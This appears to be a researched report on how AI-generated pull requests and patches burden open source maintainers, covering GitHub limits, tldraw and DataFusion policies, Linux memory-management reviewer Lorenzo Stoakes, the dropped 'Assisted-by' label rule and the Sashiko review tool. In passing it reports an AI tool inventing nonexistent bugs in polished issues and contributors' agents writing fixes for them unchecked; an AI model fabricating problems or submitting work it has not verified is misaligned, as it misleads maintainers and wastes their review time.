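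These limits do little about people who spread their pull requests across many projects. Someone who sends three to each of 20 projects has 60 open without exceeding a limit of three at any of them. GitHub acknowledged this gap in June and said it was looking for ways to catch such accounts across projects.

Some projects have chosen stricter controls. Ghostty, a terminal program, was moving to contributions by invitation. The company behind the drawing tool tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders.

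### What newcomers lose

Most of these measures depend partly on who sent the code. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, argues that this is unfair to honest beginners. Someone with a month-old account and a good first fix can look the same as someone trying out an agent. On the Transformers library, Raskin and colleagues found a bot that often gives "New GitHub account" as a reason for flagging a pull request, though an account's age doesn't show whether its owner's code works.

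According to Pipeline Mag, GitHub extended this approach on 28 October by letting maintainers exempt people from limits if either their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their pull requests. Merged pull requests are much better evidence than account age, because they show that somebody has reviewed and accepted the person's work. An old account may belong to a careful programmer or to someone who has just started using coding agents.

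The objection is weakest against the limits themselves. A limit of three restricts the person who opened 12 pull requests in an evening without affecting a beginner who has one fix to offer. Limits restrict people mainly by how much they send, which is fairer than restricting them by the age of their account.

The objection is stronger against Lamb's order of priority. A newcomer's pull request joins a growing queue of 500, behind those from people Lamb knows. DataFusion marks a pull request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later unless someone comments. A newcomer who waits without commenting could therefore have a good fix closed before anyone has read it.

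Lamb admits that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way. Newcomers can do two of the things on his list. If they use DataFusion, they can explain the problem they ran into, which is hard to do convincingly without having had it. They can also ask another contributor to review the change first. The project's guide encourages people to review each other's pull requests while they wait, so someone with no record can at least start by helping with reviews.

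The main reply to the objection is that maintainers can no longer read everything, so they have to choose somehow. ezyang, whose experience is with PyTorch, would give each outside contributor one chance. Anyone who wasted it would have to do something that takes more effort to earn attention again. He would also close unwanted changes with a brief explanation and leave the contributor to find a better solution. He concedes that this makes it harder for beginners to get started, but says AI helps them, since a patient tool can now explain an unfamiliar project. Lamb likewise thinks open source has become less valuable as a way to learn programming, because AI tools answer faster than overworked maintainers.

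This is a good answer for people who want to learn to code. It helps the projects less, because they will eventually need new maintainers and an AI tool can't teach the current ones whom to trust. Lamb seems aware of this, since he plans to focus mostly on helping people who use DataFusion and want to understand it better. Nobody knows how many such people the filters turn away. Raskin and colleagues warn that their collection may mix beginners' clumsy work with AI-generated code.

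### Failed builds, duplicates and other checkable grounds

It would be fairer to reject pull requests for reasons that anyone can check, such as a missing test, a conflict with newer code, or a failed build, meaning that the source code could not be turned into a working program. These reasons apply no matter who wrote the code, and a beginner who is given one knows what to fix.

Apache Airflow, a project for scheduling data-processing jobs, agreed to try this. It planned to automatically turn outsiders' pull requests into drafts if they failed its quality checks, and to post a comment listing what needed fixing. Collaborators were exempt, so it still mattered a little who sent the code, but a newcomer's code would reach reviewers like anyone else's if it passed. DataFusion's automatic drafts work in a similar way, after a two-week wait.

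Duplicates are harder to judge automatically. Two pull requests may link to the same issue but solve it differently, and the second may be better. DataFusion asks contributors to review any existing pull request before opening a competing one, and to explain why they didn't help with the first. Its maintainers may close a duplicate that doesn't mention the earlier one. This rule is sensible because the contributor has to compare the two, and a maintainer can quickly see whether they did.

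But rejecting pull requests on checkable grounds would catch only a small part of the slop. In Raskin and colleagues' collection, maintainers cited a failed build, a duplicate, missing evidence of testing or an issue already assigned to someone else for at most 200 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 11%. The true share could be higher, because some pull requests closed without comment may have had the same faults. Agents are also good at passing tests, so these checks will probably catch less as the tools improve.

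The pull requests that led tldraw to stop accepting outside contributions show how little a check can prove. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) writes that they looked good and passed the tests, and that his team had begun merging some. Then pull requests arrived for bugs that didn't exist, each linked to a real issue on the project's page. Ruiz traced the problem to his own AI tool, which turned his hurried notes into polished issues and sometimes made up bugs. Contributors' agents then wrote fixes without checking that the bugs existed. A filter that required passing tests and a linked issue would have let all of these pull requests through.

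Someone who knew the project had to read the issue and decide whether it made sense, and Ruiz was better placed to do that than any outsider. He concluded that since he had to do that anyway, he might as well have an AI tool write the code too, and that outsiders could help more by reporting problems and discussing designs. Most open source projects could not accept going this far. tldraw has company staff to write its code, and as Willison (2026) notes, it isn't strictly open source, because its license requires payment for production use. A volunteer project that turned away all outside code would also lose its usual way of finding new maintainers.

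For a project like DataFusion, it makes sense to apply the checkable grounds first, since they take reviewers almost no time and treat newcomers fairly. Maintainers would still have to choose among the hundreds of pull requests that pass. They could reserve an hour or two a week to review a random selection of those from first-time contributors, so that a good fix from a newcomer might get reviewed. Regular contributors, who were already waiting weeks at DataFusion, would then wait a little longer.

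## The Linux memory management reviewer who cut back in November 2026

Around 11 November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes left the list of people who receive patches for several parts of Linux memory management. An overloaded reviewer can do this, but Linux can't limit each contributor to three open patches, as DataFusion does with pull requests, because anyone can email a mailing list as often as they like.

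The memory management subsystem, or "mm", decides which program gets which part of a computer's memory. It divides the memory into small blocks called pages, usually four kilobytes each, and keeps tables that map the addresses a program uses to the pages that hold its data. When memory runs short, it reclaims pages, for example by moving data to disk if no program has used it recently.

Every program depends on those tables, so a mistake in them can do damage anywhere on the machine. Suppose the kernel mistakenly gives another program a page that a web browser is still using. That program could read a password the browser had stored there, or overwrite the browser's data. The browser might crash an hour later in correct code, which makes it hard to trace the crash to the patch that caused it. Artuc (2026), in *Linux Memory Had One Maintainer for 26 Years*, attributes 17.9% of the kernel's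 security vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2024 to memory management, which makes up 164 of the kernel's tens of thousands of source files.

### What Stoakes gave up

Stoakes works for the chip designer Arm, has contributed to Linux since 2014 and wrote a book about its memory manager, according to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода*. He still maintains some parts of memory management but gave up reviewing patches for parts that other people maintain. Tom's Hardware lists these as the core code, reclaim, transparent huge pages (which combine many small pages into one large one), code written in Rust, and a miscellaneous section.

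TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his message to the mailing list, in which he blamed "the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series" (a series is a set of related patches). He apologised and wrote that he no longer had time to review much outside the areas he maintains and wanted a more manageable inbox. Leaving the reviewer list reduces his email because contributors look up whom to email in a file called MAINTAINERS, which lists the maintainers and reviewers of each part of the kernel.

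Press accounts differ on what happened to his work. CNews reports that he divided his flow of patches among four people, but this looks like a misreading. Stoakes wrote that he had separated "the patches" by area so that David, Andrew, and Alice and Danilo could each take the relevant ones. Those patches were his own edits to the MAINTAINERS file, which the maintainers of each area had to accept. He did not ask anyone to take over his reviews. CNews also reports that he is leaving the core of the kernel, but "core" here means a section of memory management. Tom's Hardware reports that he is keeping a role in KVM, the kernel's virtualisation code, but he mentioned no such role in the message that TechPowerUp quotes.

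He had also cut back before November. Stoakes (2024), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*, gave up reviewing one of the kernel's memory allocators because he lacked the time, and did not mention AI. On 26 August 2026, syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel testing system, recorded a patch that would remove him as a maintainer of transparent huge pages. He was apparently still a reviewer for that area in November, so he seems to have left it in two steps.

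### "Half of what I see"

Stoakes had complained about AI-generated patches all year. In January, during an argument with Torvalds over the kernel's documentation on AI, he said he was seeing much more slop, according to PC Gamer's *there is zero point in talking about ai slop*. In the spring, he wrote as ljs on a social network for kernel developers that the AI abuse he had feared was now happening. Another developer thought the sender in that case was plainly an AI agent because it answered objections with phrases like "I now understand your concerns".

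By July he was warning that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware. In October he complained about a thousand poor submissions falling on two or three people. The figure seems more like an illustration than a count, but even at five minutes each, a thousand rejections would take 83 hours, or about 28 hours each for three people. In November he estimated that slop was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more".

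Stoakes knows the code and reads the patches, so his estimate deserves some weight. But he made it when he was fed up, and like the estimates in the Linux Foundation survey, it is an impression rather than a count. It also covers only what reached him in one subsystem. Developers often can't prove that a patch came from an AI tool if the sender denies it, though an outright fake may be obvious.

The only kernel-wide figure to compare with his is much lower. Lunduke (2026), in *AI Generated Patches to Linux Kernel Hits New Record High*, put the AI-generated share of all code submissions at 8% in June. Stoakes could still be right, because slop could be far more common in his inbox than across the kernel, and the two figures are five months apart. The mailing list's archive is public, so someone could get a better estimate by drawing a few hundred memory management patches at random and asking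 several experienced developers to judge each one independently.

His decision to give up these roles is better evidence of the strain than his estimate, because it reduced his influence over code he knows unusually well, and he probably wouldn't have accepted that over a minor nuisance. Volume has also risen outside his inbox. Three days before the news broke, Torvalds (2026) called the first test version of Linux 7.4 the largest ever in *Linux 7.4-rc2*.

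In his message, Stoakes blamed the throughput of patches, which includes good ones as well as slop. According to Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code*, he himself had an LLM find bottlenecks in the kernel build process, and one kind of full build became up to 36% faster. He called much of the code it wrote "hideous". An expert who can recognise and fix such code before submitting it saves reviewers that work.

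### Too few reviewers before the AI patches

Memory management was short of reviewers before AI patches became common. In a September 2025 message to Andrew Morton, who leads the subsystem, Stoakes called his review workload "insane" (signed Lorenzo, 2025). He hoped a holiday of two and a half weeks would prevent burnout, and he wanted a way to ask people to slow down. Even during the merge window, when Torvalds takes in the previous months' work, there had been almost as many patches to review as in the weeks after it. AI slop was probably a small part of his load then. Maintainers on GitHub were only starting to label pull requests as slop, though their labels are a poor guide to kernel email.

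Some of the people named in the MAINTAINERS file were also doing little of the work. In March 2026, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*, revised the entry for the code that decides which memory pages to reclaim first. Two of its maintainers, both at Google, had been inactive for more than a year. The patch made them reviewers and added four other reviewers. This left Morton as the only maintainer, with seven reviewers who can comment on a patch but can't accept it.

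Less than four weeks later, on 21 April, Morton announced that he intended to begin stepping away. LWN's *A new era for memory-management maintainership* (2026) reported that he had maintained the code since before memory management was considered a separate subsystem. At a summit soon afterwards, developers discussed how to replace him but left many questions open. Artuc's title overstates the change by describing Morton as quitting, since he was still sending the subsystem's patches to Torvalds in October.

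The way the subsystem accepts patches adds to the load. In March, one developer called memory management "chaotic" and said it was in "default-take-everything mode", where bad patches went in unless the maintainers below Morton objected. The comment came in a discussion started by Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer. The comment sounds a lot like Stoakes, so it may not independently support his view.

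This habit matters more as the number of patches grows. If patches go in unless somebody objects, a reviewer has to read each one in time to stop it, and any week off carries a risk. An overworked reviewer can leave a patch alone if it needs approval to go in, though the sender then bears the delay. Morton did say in March that he would wait longer before taking patches, partly so that authors could answer comments from an AI review tool. Stoakes objected to making those answers compulsory, according to Tux Machines' *LWN is Promoting LLM Slop, Makes Excuses for "Age Verification" (Surveillance)* (2026).

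The figures suggest that "take everything" is an exaggeration. Phoronix's *539 MM Patches Merged For Linux 7.4 From Optimizations To More DAMON* gives a reviewed rate of 76% for the batch Morton sent in October. About 130 patches therefore went in without a recorded review, which is a lot for code this sensitive. But LWN found a reviewer's tag on only about half of all kernel changes in Linux 6.16, so memory management looks fairly careful by comparison, if the two counts were made in roughly the same way.

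Stoakes probably cut back in 2026 rather than later because of AI, and the extra patches fell so heavily on him because there was a shortage of reviewers. If the slop stopped but good AI patches kept arriving, his load would be lighter than it is now but probably still heavier than the one he called insane in 2025.

### Burnout before AI patches

In August 2023 Darrick Wong resigned as maintainer of XFS, one of the file systems that Linux uses to organise data on disks. In a message reproduced in *XFS File-System Maintainer Stepping Down* (Larabel, 2023), he wrote that he had done the job for six years and had burned out "years ago". Wong had been senior developer, reviewer, tester, bug sorter and release manager, and sometimes dealt with managers. He thought XFS had enough work for 20 full-time people and about half that many people to do it.

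In 2023 Wong complained about "AI-generated corner case bug reports" that didn't come from actual users. He probably meant reports from automated tools that feed a program strange input until it fails, since few kernel bug reports came from LLMs then. His other complaints would be familiar to Stoakes. New features arrived with too little explanation, and Wong had to work out whether each would break the others. When other reviewers said nothing, he couldn't tell if that meant approval.

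He decided to divide the job. He wrote down everything he had been doing, nominated Chandan Babu of Oracle as release manager, and proposed separate people for testing, sorting bugs, community management and older versions. He kept reviewing patches, which Stoakes gave up while keeping his maintainer roles. In a kernel discussion that same month, Josef, in *[MAINTAINERS SUMMIT] Maintainer burnout*, also recommended replacing single maintainers with groups and automating as much as possible.

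Memory management has been recruiting some reviewers. In June 2026 Stoakes asked Lance Yang to review the code that works out which programs are using a given page, and Yang (2026) gladly accepted in *Re*. Patches that syzbot checked in August and September proposed three more reviewers for parts of the subsystem. But listing someone in the MAINTAINERS file doesn't guarantee that they will spend time reviewing, as the two inactive maintainers showed.

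### Other developers' experience

Corbet had begun to feel the same stress by March. A newcomer had sent a pile of machine-generated patches that supposedly filled gaps in the memory management documentation, but never replied when reviewers asked sharp questions. Corbet sees part of the kernel's review process as a test of whether people are serious, and thinks someone who had written all those pages by hand would at least have tried to defend them.

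Networking developers have described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by AI-driven patches and bug reports, according to NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports*. They have postponed some fixes until the next kernel version and removed old code that was attracting reports. Stoakes's trouble is therefore unlikely to have come only from how Morton runs memory management.

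Greg Kroah-Hartman, who releases the stable kernels, is more positive. In March he said that AI-generated security reports had recently gone from slop to real findings, according to PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI*. He had tried a "really stupid prompt" and got back a list of 60 problems with a fix for each. Two thirds of the fixes were right, and he thought even the wrong ones pointed to fairly real problems.

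That result supports Stoakes as well. One person with one careless prompt produced 60 patches, about 20 of them wrong, and someone who knew the code had to find out which. Kroah-Hartman did that work himself, but if a stranger had mailed all 60 to the list, the reviewers would have had to do it.

Kroah-Hartman rejects all AI patches except valid security fixes in the staging area, where beginners practise on simple clean-ups, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*. An AI tool could do the clean-ups quickly, but then the beginners would learn nothing, and the kernel needs some of them to become reviewers.

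Who sends a patch also affects how developers receive it. In mid-2026, memory management developers were evaluating two large patch sets that respected colleagues had written with an LLM's help. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reported that these were received rather differently from the flood of AI-assisted patches by unknown developers. But a large patch set takes a long time to read even when it comes from an established developer.

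### Review since the announcement

It is too early to tell whether memory management patches are getting less review. The 76% review rate dates from before Stoakes's announcement. On 16 November LWN quoted Torvalds calling the third test version of Linux 7.4 "fairly normal", with many changes, most of them tiny. That is mildly reassuring about the release as a whole, but flaws in a patch that nobody read carefully can go unnoticed for months. Nobody has publicly taken over the reviews that Stoakes gave up, though networking gained another maintainer in late November.

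The next reviewed rate should come around the end of the year, with the memory management patches for the version after 7.4. A clear fall from 76% would suggest that the remaining reviewers could not make up for his absence. If the rate holds, they may have taken on his share of the reviews, or they may be reading each patch less carefully.

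## The Linux rule on labelling AI-assisted patches, adopted and dropped

Stoakes was asking for an official kernel policy on AI in the summer of 2025, more than a year before he cut back his reviewing. The project adopted one in early 2026, and part of it required contributors to label patches made with AI's help. By October 2026 only about a tenth of changes had the label, and senior maintainers agreed to drop the labelling rule.

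### What the rule required

Every Linux patch has a "Signed-off-by" line with the sender's name. By adding it, the sender certifies their right to contribute the code under the kernel's license. Under the 2026 rule, an AI tool may never add this line. A person has to read all the generated code, sign for it and take responsibility for any trouble it causes, including legal trouble, as Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) explained in April.

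The label was a separate line, beginning "Assisted-by", that named the AI tool and its model version. Contributors could also list other programs they used to check the code. In March, Harry Wentland wrote a patch so that the kernel's checking script would recognise the label, and he gave the example "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and sparse are older code analysis tools.

The October agreement covers only the label. A person must still sign for every patch and answer for it.

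### From one surprising patch to a rule

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin revealed in a conference talk that he had used an LLM to write a patch. Corbet recounts in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) that this surprised several people, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. David Alan Gilbert then proposed a label for all automatically generated code, whether or not an LLM had produced it. Levin suggested crediting the AI tool with the existing line for human co-developers. David Hildenbrand, a memory management developer, thought "Assisted-by" would fit better.

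Some developers wanted to decide first whether the kernel should accept AI-written code. Vlastimil Babka and Stoakes worried that adding instructions for coding assistants would look like an official welcome. Kees Cook replied that nobody could enforce a ban, and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the policy.

Supporters of a permanent record mainly wanted to be able to search it later. If one tool turned out to write a particular kind of bug, developers could find every patch it had helped with. Laurent Pinchart, who later defended the label against Torvalds, thought it would also help to track down copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski argued that the information mattered only during review, so keeping it in the kernel's history was free advertising for AI companies. Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred to put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches and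 does not become part of that history.

Kernel developers discussed the labelling of AI-assisted patches at the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about 30 of them, held in Tokyo on 10 December 2025. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) shows that most of them had dealt with little AI-written code. When Christian Brauner asked who used LLMs for coding, about four people raised their hands. Torvalds called the problems with such code hypothetical so far and was more interested in AI tools that could review patches.

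The developers agreed that a person must be accountable for each patch and that maintainers could reject AI-generated ones. Labelling was more contentious. Torvalds saw no need for a label. He wanted to encourage disclosure and see what worked, without hard rules about how to do it. Ted Ts'o pointed out that some people would lie, but Dan Williams thought a rule would at least show that the community valued openness.

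Levin argued, more practically, that AI tools follow instructions, so they would add a label themselves if the documentation included a request for one. He promised to write the request and said he would not try to enforce it. Levin's *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* (2025) followed on 23 December. His plan depended on the tools reading the kernel's documentation, but an LLM that someone consults in a separate chat window may never receive it.

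In the spring Corbet added a stricter version of the request to the main guide for submitting patches, hoping a few more contributors would notice it. Under the new wording, leaving out the label "may impede the acceptance of your work", though few maintainers were asking about AI use.

### Doubts in July, agreement in October

By the summer some maintainers wanted to shrink the label or remove it. On 1 July, Brauner's *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the tool's name with "LLM", for the reason Kicinski had given a year earlier. The next day Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed dropping the requirement, because many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the label was already useful for many patches in his subsystems.

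Others complained that the label didn't show how much of the work AI had done. One developer gave mock examples ranging from translating the description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to let each subsystem make its own rule. That would have suited memory management, where some reviewers wanted the label, but contributors who work on several parts of the kernel would have had to learn several rules.

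The summit met again in Prague on 8 October 2026. The fullest account outside LWN's report is LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*. LWN had counted 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to the seventh test version, and 1,884 of them, about 10%, had the label. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs. That is a much larger share than the four raised hands ten months earlier, even allowing for the difference between a room of senior maintainers and everyone who sends patches.

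Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use of AI because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed of using AI, and he worried that a compulsory label would discourage people from using the tools. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the label useful, but most people at the meeting did not.

People at the meeting agreed to remove the label, although maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. They suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had proposed in 2025.

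The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. News reports quickly described the rule as gone. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) did so in its headline, though its text only calls the change certain to proceed. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* instead reported that several prominent maintainers backed the patch but nobody had merged it. That was the position on 16 October, and it is unclear whether Torvalds has merged it since.

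### What a missing label was worth

A simple calculation shows why the label was of so little use to reviewers. It is only an illustration because it relies on a guess by Airlie, which was about people rather than patches, and someone who uses an LLM for one patch may write the next one by hand.

Suppose that 90% of the patches were AI-assisted and that every labelled patch was one of them. Labelled patches made up 10.2% of the total, so another 79.8% were AI-assisted without a label. Unlabelled patches of both kinds made up 89.8%. The chance that an unlabelled patch was AI-assisted is therefore

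0.798 ÷ 0.898 ≈ 89%.

A reviewer who put the chance at 90% before looking for a label would put it at 89% after finding none, a change too small to help decide how to read the patch.

The result depends heavily on the 90%, as the table shows.

| Assumed share of patches that were AI-assisted | Share of those with a label | Chance that an unlabelled patch was AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
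| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 70% | 15% | 67% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

If AI had helped with only a fifth of the patches, about half of those would have had the label, and a missing label would have been decent evidence that the developer had not used AI. LWN considers the true share of AI-assisted patches to be much higher than 10%, but nobody has measured it. Lunduke's figure of 8% for June is close to the labelled share and may come from the same labels. If so, it is little help in judging whether Stoakes was right that half of what he saw was slop.

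The count also covers only changes that went into the kernel, and the people who sent the worst of the rejected patches were probably the least likely to use the label. In January, Torvalds had told Stoakes that documentation would not stop slop because the people who send it don't label their patches.

A label reliably showed that AI had been involved. But it also showed that the sender had read the rule and was willing to follow it, so a reviewer who was stricter with labelled patches would have been punishing the more conscientious contributors. One reviewer in the July discussion had a better use for the label, as an easy way to raise the subject of AI with the sender.

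Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" label in Prague, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. If 90% of patches really are AI-assisted, the suggestion could make sense, because a label is most informative when it marks the rare case. But senders would also have a reason to lie, since the label would earn them extra help.

The label was also poorly suited to the searches its supporters had planned in 2025. At the Tokyo summit, Steve Rostedt imagined a court ruling, years later, that some AI model had reproduced copyrighted code. If Airlie's guess is right, a search for the labels would find about one in nine AI-assisted patches.

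US law does not grant copyright in purely AI-generated material. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the change, argues that nobody will therefore be able to enforce Linux's license, the GPL, if nobody can tell which parts of Linux came from AI. This seems exaggerated, because people wrote most of the kernel before these tools existed, and the label never marked which lines of a patch came from AI. But the post's concern about the record is fair, since anyone who wants to know in five years how a change was made will have to find the original email.

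### Pinchart and Torvalds

Pinchart, who founded the software company Ideas on Board, thought a rule could be useful even if people broke it. In July he had written that he hoped the vast majority of contributors who knew about the rule would follow it, even if the label brought them a tougher review. He added that those who tried to deceive maintainers could expect their patches to be held to a higher standard or rejected. On 13 October, replying to Levin's patch, he opposed removing the label unless another form of disclosure was required. He argued that a policy makes the project's expectations clear, and he feared that without one contributors would object whenever a maintainer asked about AI.

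The sign-off supports his argument. Maintainers can't check whether a sender has the right to contribute the code, and Ts'o had remarked in Tokyo that people could already submit work their employers hadn't cleared. The kernel keeps the sign-off anyway, because it makes the duty explicit and attaches a person's name to it. The low compliance figure isn't conclusive either, since nobody knows how many of the people who left out the label had heard of it.

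Torvalds answered the same day. He wrote that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'" and sarcastically suggested that the kernel also ban compilers, so that people would have to prove themselves in assembly language, and then text editors, because the backspace key hides typing mistakes. He said that he expects people to do their best and understand what they are doing, and that their choice of tools doesn't show whether they do.

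Much of this argued against a ban, while Pinchart was arguing for disclosure. He and Torvalds still both want contributors to understand their patches, and neither wants to force anyone to use AI or stop using it. When Pinchart asked at the summit, Torvalds confirmed that the project was not trying to push out developers who avoid LLMs.

Pinchart and Torvalds disagree on whether contributors are obliged to tell reviewers how they made a patch. Pinchart thinks they are, and that reviewers need a written rule to cite when they ask. Torvalds encourages contributors to be open about it but would judge them only on the code and how well they understand it.

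Torvalds's work that month is good evidence that someone can use AI heavily and still understand the result. He had experimented with an LLM on a separate project for months but first used one on the kernel in the week before the summit, to revise an old patch of his. The patch reduces contention when many programs read the same file data already in memory. On his laptop, eight threads reading one file went from about 10 million reads per second to 30 million. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold gain in a specially written test, but Torvalds expects no real workload to come near that.

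He also disclosed far more than the label required. According to the description accompanying the code, an AI coding assistant, under his direction, wrote the code and test programs, reviewed them and drafted the description. He put "with-llm" in the name of the development branch as well.

Torvalds is right that the label was a poor test of understanding, but his own test takes reviewers more work. They have to read the patch, ask questions and judge the answers, which may be AI text the sender pasted in, as Lamb found at DataFusion. A sentence or two on how the patch was written would help reviewers decide where to start. The cover letter is a better place for that than a one-line label, but Pinchart objects that nobody now has to write it. Contributors who didn't disclose AI use when the rule required it have even less reason to do so now that disclosure is only suggested.

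### Making it harder for newcomers

Torvalds has defended AI tools all year. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Reaffirms That Linux Is Not "Anti-AI"* reproduces a July message in which he told anyone who objected to the tools to copy the kernel and develop it separately, or walk away. He also admitted that the tools could be painful for maintainers, and said he wanted to make them help with maintainers' work.

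In Prague he blamed the strain on people rather than on LLMs. He said more and more patches come from people who don't know the kernel or how to use the tools, and he advised maintainers to give those patches low priority. He also said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers and to stop teaching them how to do it, something Kroah-Hartman has done for years.

He sets a high standard for using the tools. He said it took him about six months to set up his LLM so that it stopped giving bad answers, and he ends each session with a clean-up pass that takes a couple of hours. A free account can't do that much work. Corbet asked whether this might shut out talented newcomers. According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, Torvalds replied that the kernel project wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources. Khan had raised this worry in Tokyo,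 pointing out that most AI work on the kernel was happening inside companies.

Torvalds was kinder to beginners at a conference in Prague that month. He called AI a "gateway drug" into programming and liked that it made first attempts less discouraging, according to TechRadar's *Linux founder Linus Torvalds says AI is a “gateway drug” into programming*. But he wanted people to start with toy projects and to be very careful with anything important, which plainly includes the kernel.

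LWN had counted nearly 800 first-time contributors in the 7.3 cycle by the time of the summit. The final figure was 807 out of 3,021 developers, or 27%, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*, and both numbers were records. This is weak support for Torvalds's diagnosis, because all 807 got at least one change accepted, and some may be experienced engineers whose employers had just assigned them to kernel work. The people he was complaining about are more likely to be among those whose patches were never accepted.

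Making it harder to contribute would reduce the load on reviewers fairly quickly. It would also leave fewer reviewers later, because reviewers start out as newcomers, and memory management already has too few reviewers. Kroah-Hartman expects the current rush of patches to last only about 18 months, so a temporary barrier would be safer than a permanent one.

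## AI tools that review patches: Sashiko and GitHub Copilot

If people can't read every patch, an AI tool could save them some work by reading patches first. Sashiko has reviewed patches sent to the main kernel mailing list since March 2026, and GitHub has offered a similar reviewer for pull requests since early 2025. Both tools find real problems, but Sashiko also reports some that don't exist, and people have to separate those from the real ones.

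### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko grew out of work by Chris Mason, a Meta engineer who created the Btrfs file system. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative* reports that in early 2026 he asked other developers to comment on his prompts, which give an LLM detailed instructions for reviewing kernel code. Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google built a larger system around these prompts, and Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the foundation owns the code and Google pays for all the computing and model use.

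To review the ten-line fix for a network driver that crashes when a cable comes loose, Sashiko collects the email from the mailing list and tries to apply the patch to a copy of the kernel. If the developer wrote the patch for a different version, it may not apply, and Sashiko then doesn't review it. If the patch applies, Sashiko gives it to the LLM with related earlier changes and the contents of the files involved. It also adds Mason's general prompts and any for that subsystem, which state facts that the code relies on.

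The LLM then examines the patch in seven stages, which the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* describes:

1. Does the overall design make sense, and would the change break programs that depend on the kernel?
2. Does the code do what the description says?
3. Are there logic errors, or failures that the code doesn't handle?
4. Does the code release memory too early, twice or never?
5. Could two parts of the kernel interfere with each other, or block each other, when they run at once?
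6. Does the change open a security hole?
7. If it is a driver, does it handle the hardware correctly?

Sashiko turns the results into a review in four more stages. It first merges duplicate concerns. It then compares the concerns with those that the LLM dismissed earlier, and keeps only the ones supported by the code. In the tenth stage it checks the remaining concerns again, removes false positives and estimates how serious each problem is. In the last stage it writes a polite email with comments next to the relevant lines.

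For the driver fix, the fourth stage might raise the concern that the patch frees a block of memory that another function frees later. If another stage found that the second function checks whether the memory has already been freed, the ninth stage should drop the concern. But an LLM both finds and filters the concerns, so if it has misunderstood how the network card works, it may make the same mistake in both steps.

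At first, people had to look up the reviews on Sashiko's website. Gushchin planned to email reviews for subsystems that wanted them, and to let each subsystem choose whether they went only to the patch's author, also to maintainers or volunteers, or to everyone on the mailing list.

### Half of the bugs that people missed

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bug fixes. Each had a "Fixes" tag, which names the change that introduced the bug, so he could compare the reviews with a known answer. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. A couple of months earlier it had found just over 30%, and he credits the rise to better models, prompts and review stages. The project's later documentation gives 53.6% with the same model.

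All of these bugs had got past human reviewers, and the documentation suggests that this makes Sashiko in some sense "already above the human level". That comparison is unfair to people, because the test contains only bugs that reviewers missed. It leaves out every bug they caught before a merge, some of which Sashiko might miss. Still, finding half of the bugs that would otherwise have gone into the kernel is very useful, and Gushchin points out that some of the rest, such as performance problems, are hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

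A tool can also find more bugs by reporting more, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Sashiko's documentation puts the false positive rate "well within 20%", based on a limited number of manual checks, and describes most of the false positives as a grey area. In March, Gushchin said Sashiko was rarely dead wrong but sometimes nitpicked. He asked for better tests, including a set of patches that experts agreed had nothing wrong with them.

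Sashiko was clearly useful when it reviewed patches by Kiryl Shutsemau of Meta, who had been working on a way to track which memory a program is actively using. The review pointed out six bugs that were already in the kernel's memory management code. Shutsemau put six fixes at the front of his patch set. Reviewers asked him to keep fixes apart from the new feature, so on 29 May he sent them separately, each with a line crediting Sashiko for the report. Stoakes (2026) quotes the exchange in *userfaultfd/pagemap*.

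Without the review, those bugs might have stayed in the kernel for years. But Shutsemau had to write six fixes that weren't part of his feature, and other people had to review them. Brian Exelbierd used Sashiko's public data to measure how often it comments on code outside the patch. Most reviews had no such comments, but those that did often had several, according to LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026). He probably undercounted, because he searched for phrases such as "pre-existing". A reader pointed him to a review that was entirely about old problems but didn't label them that way.

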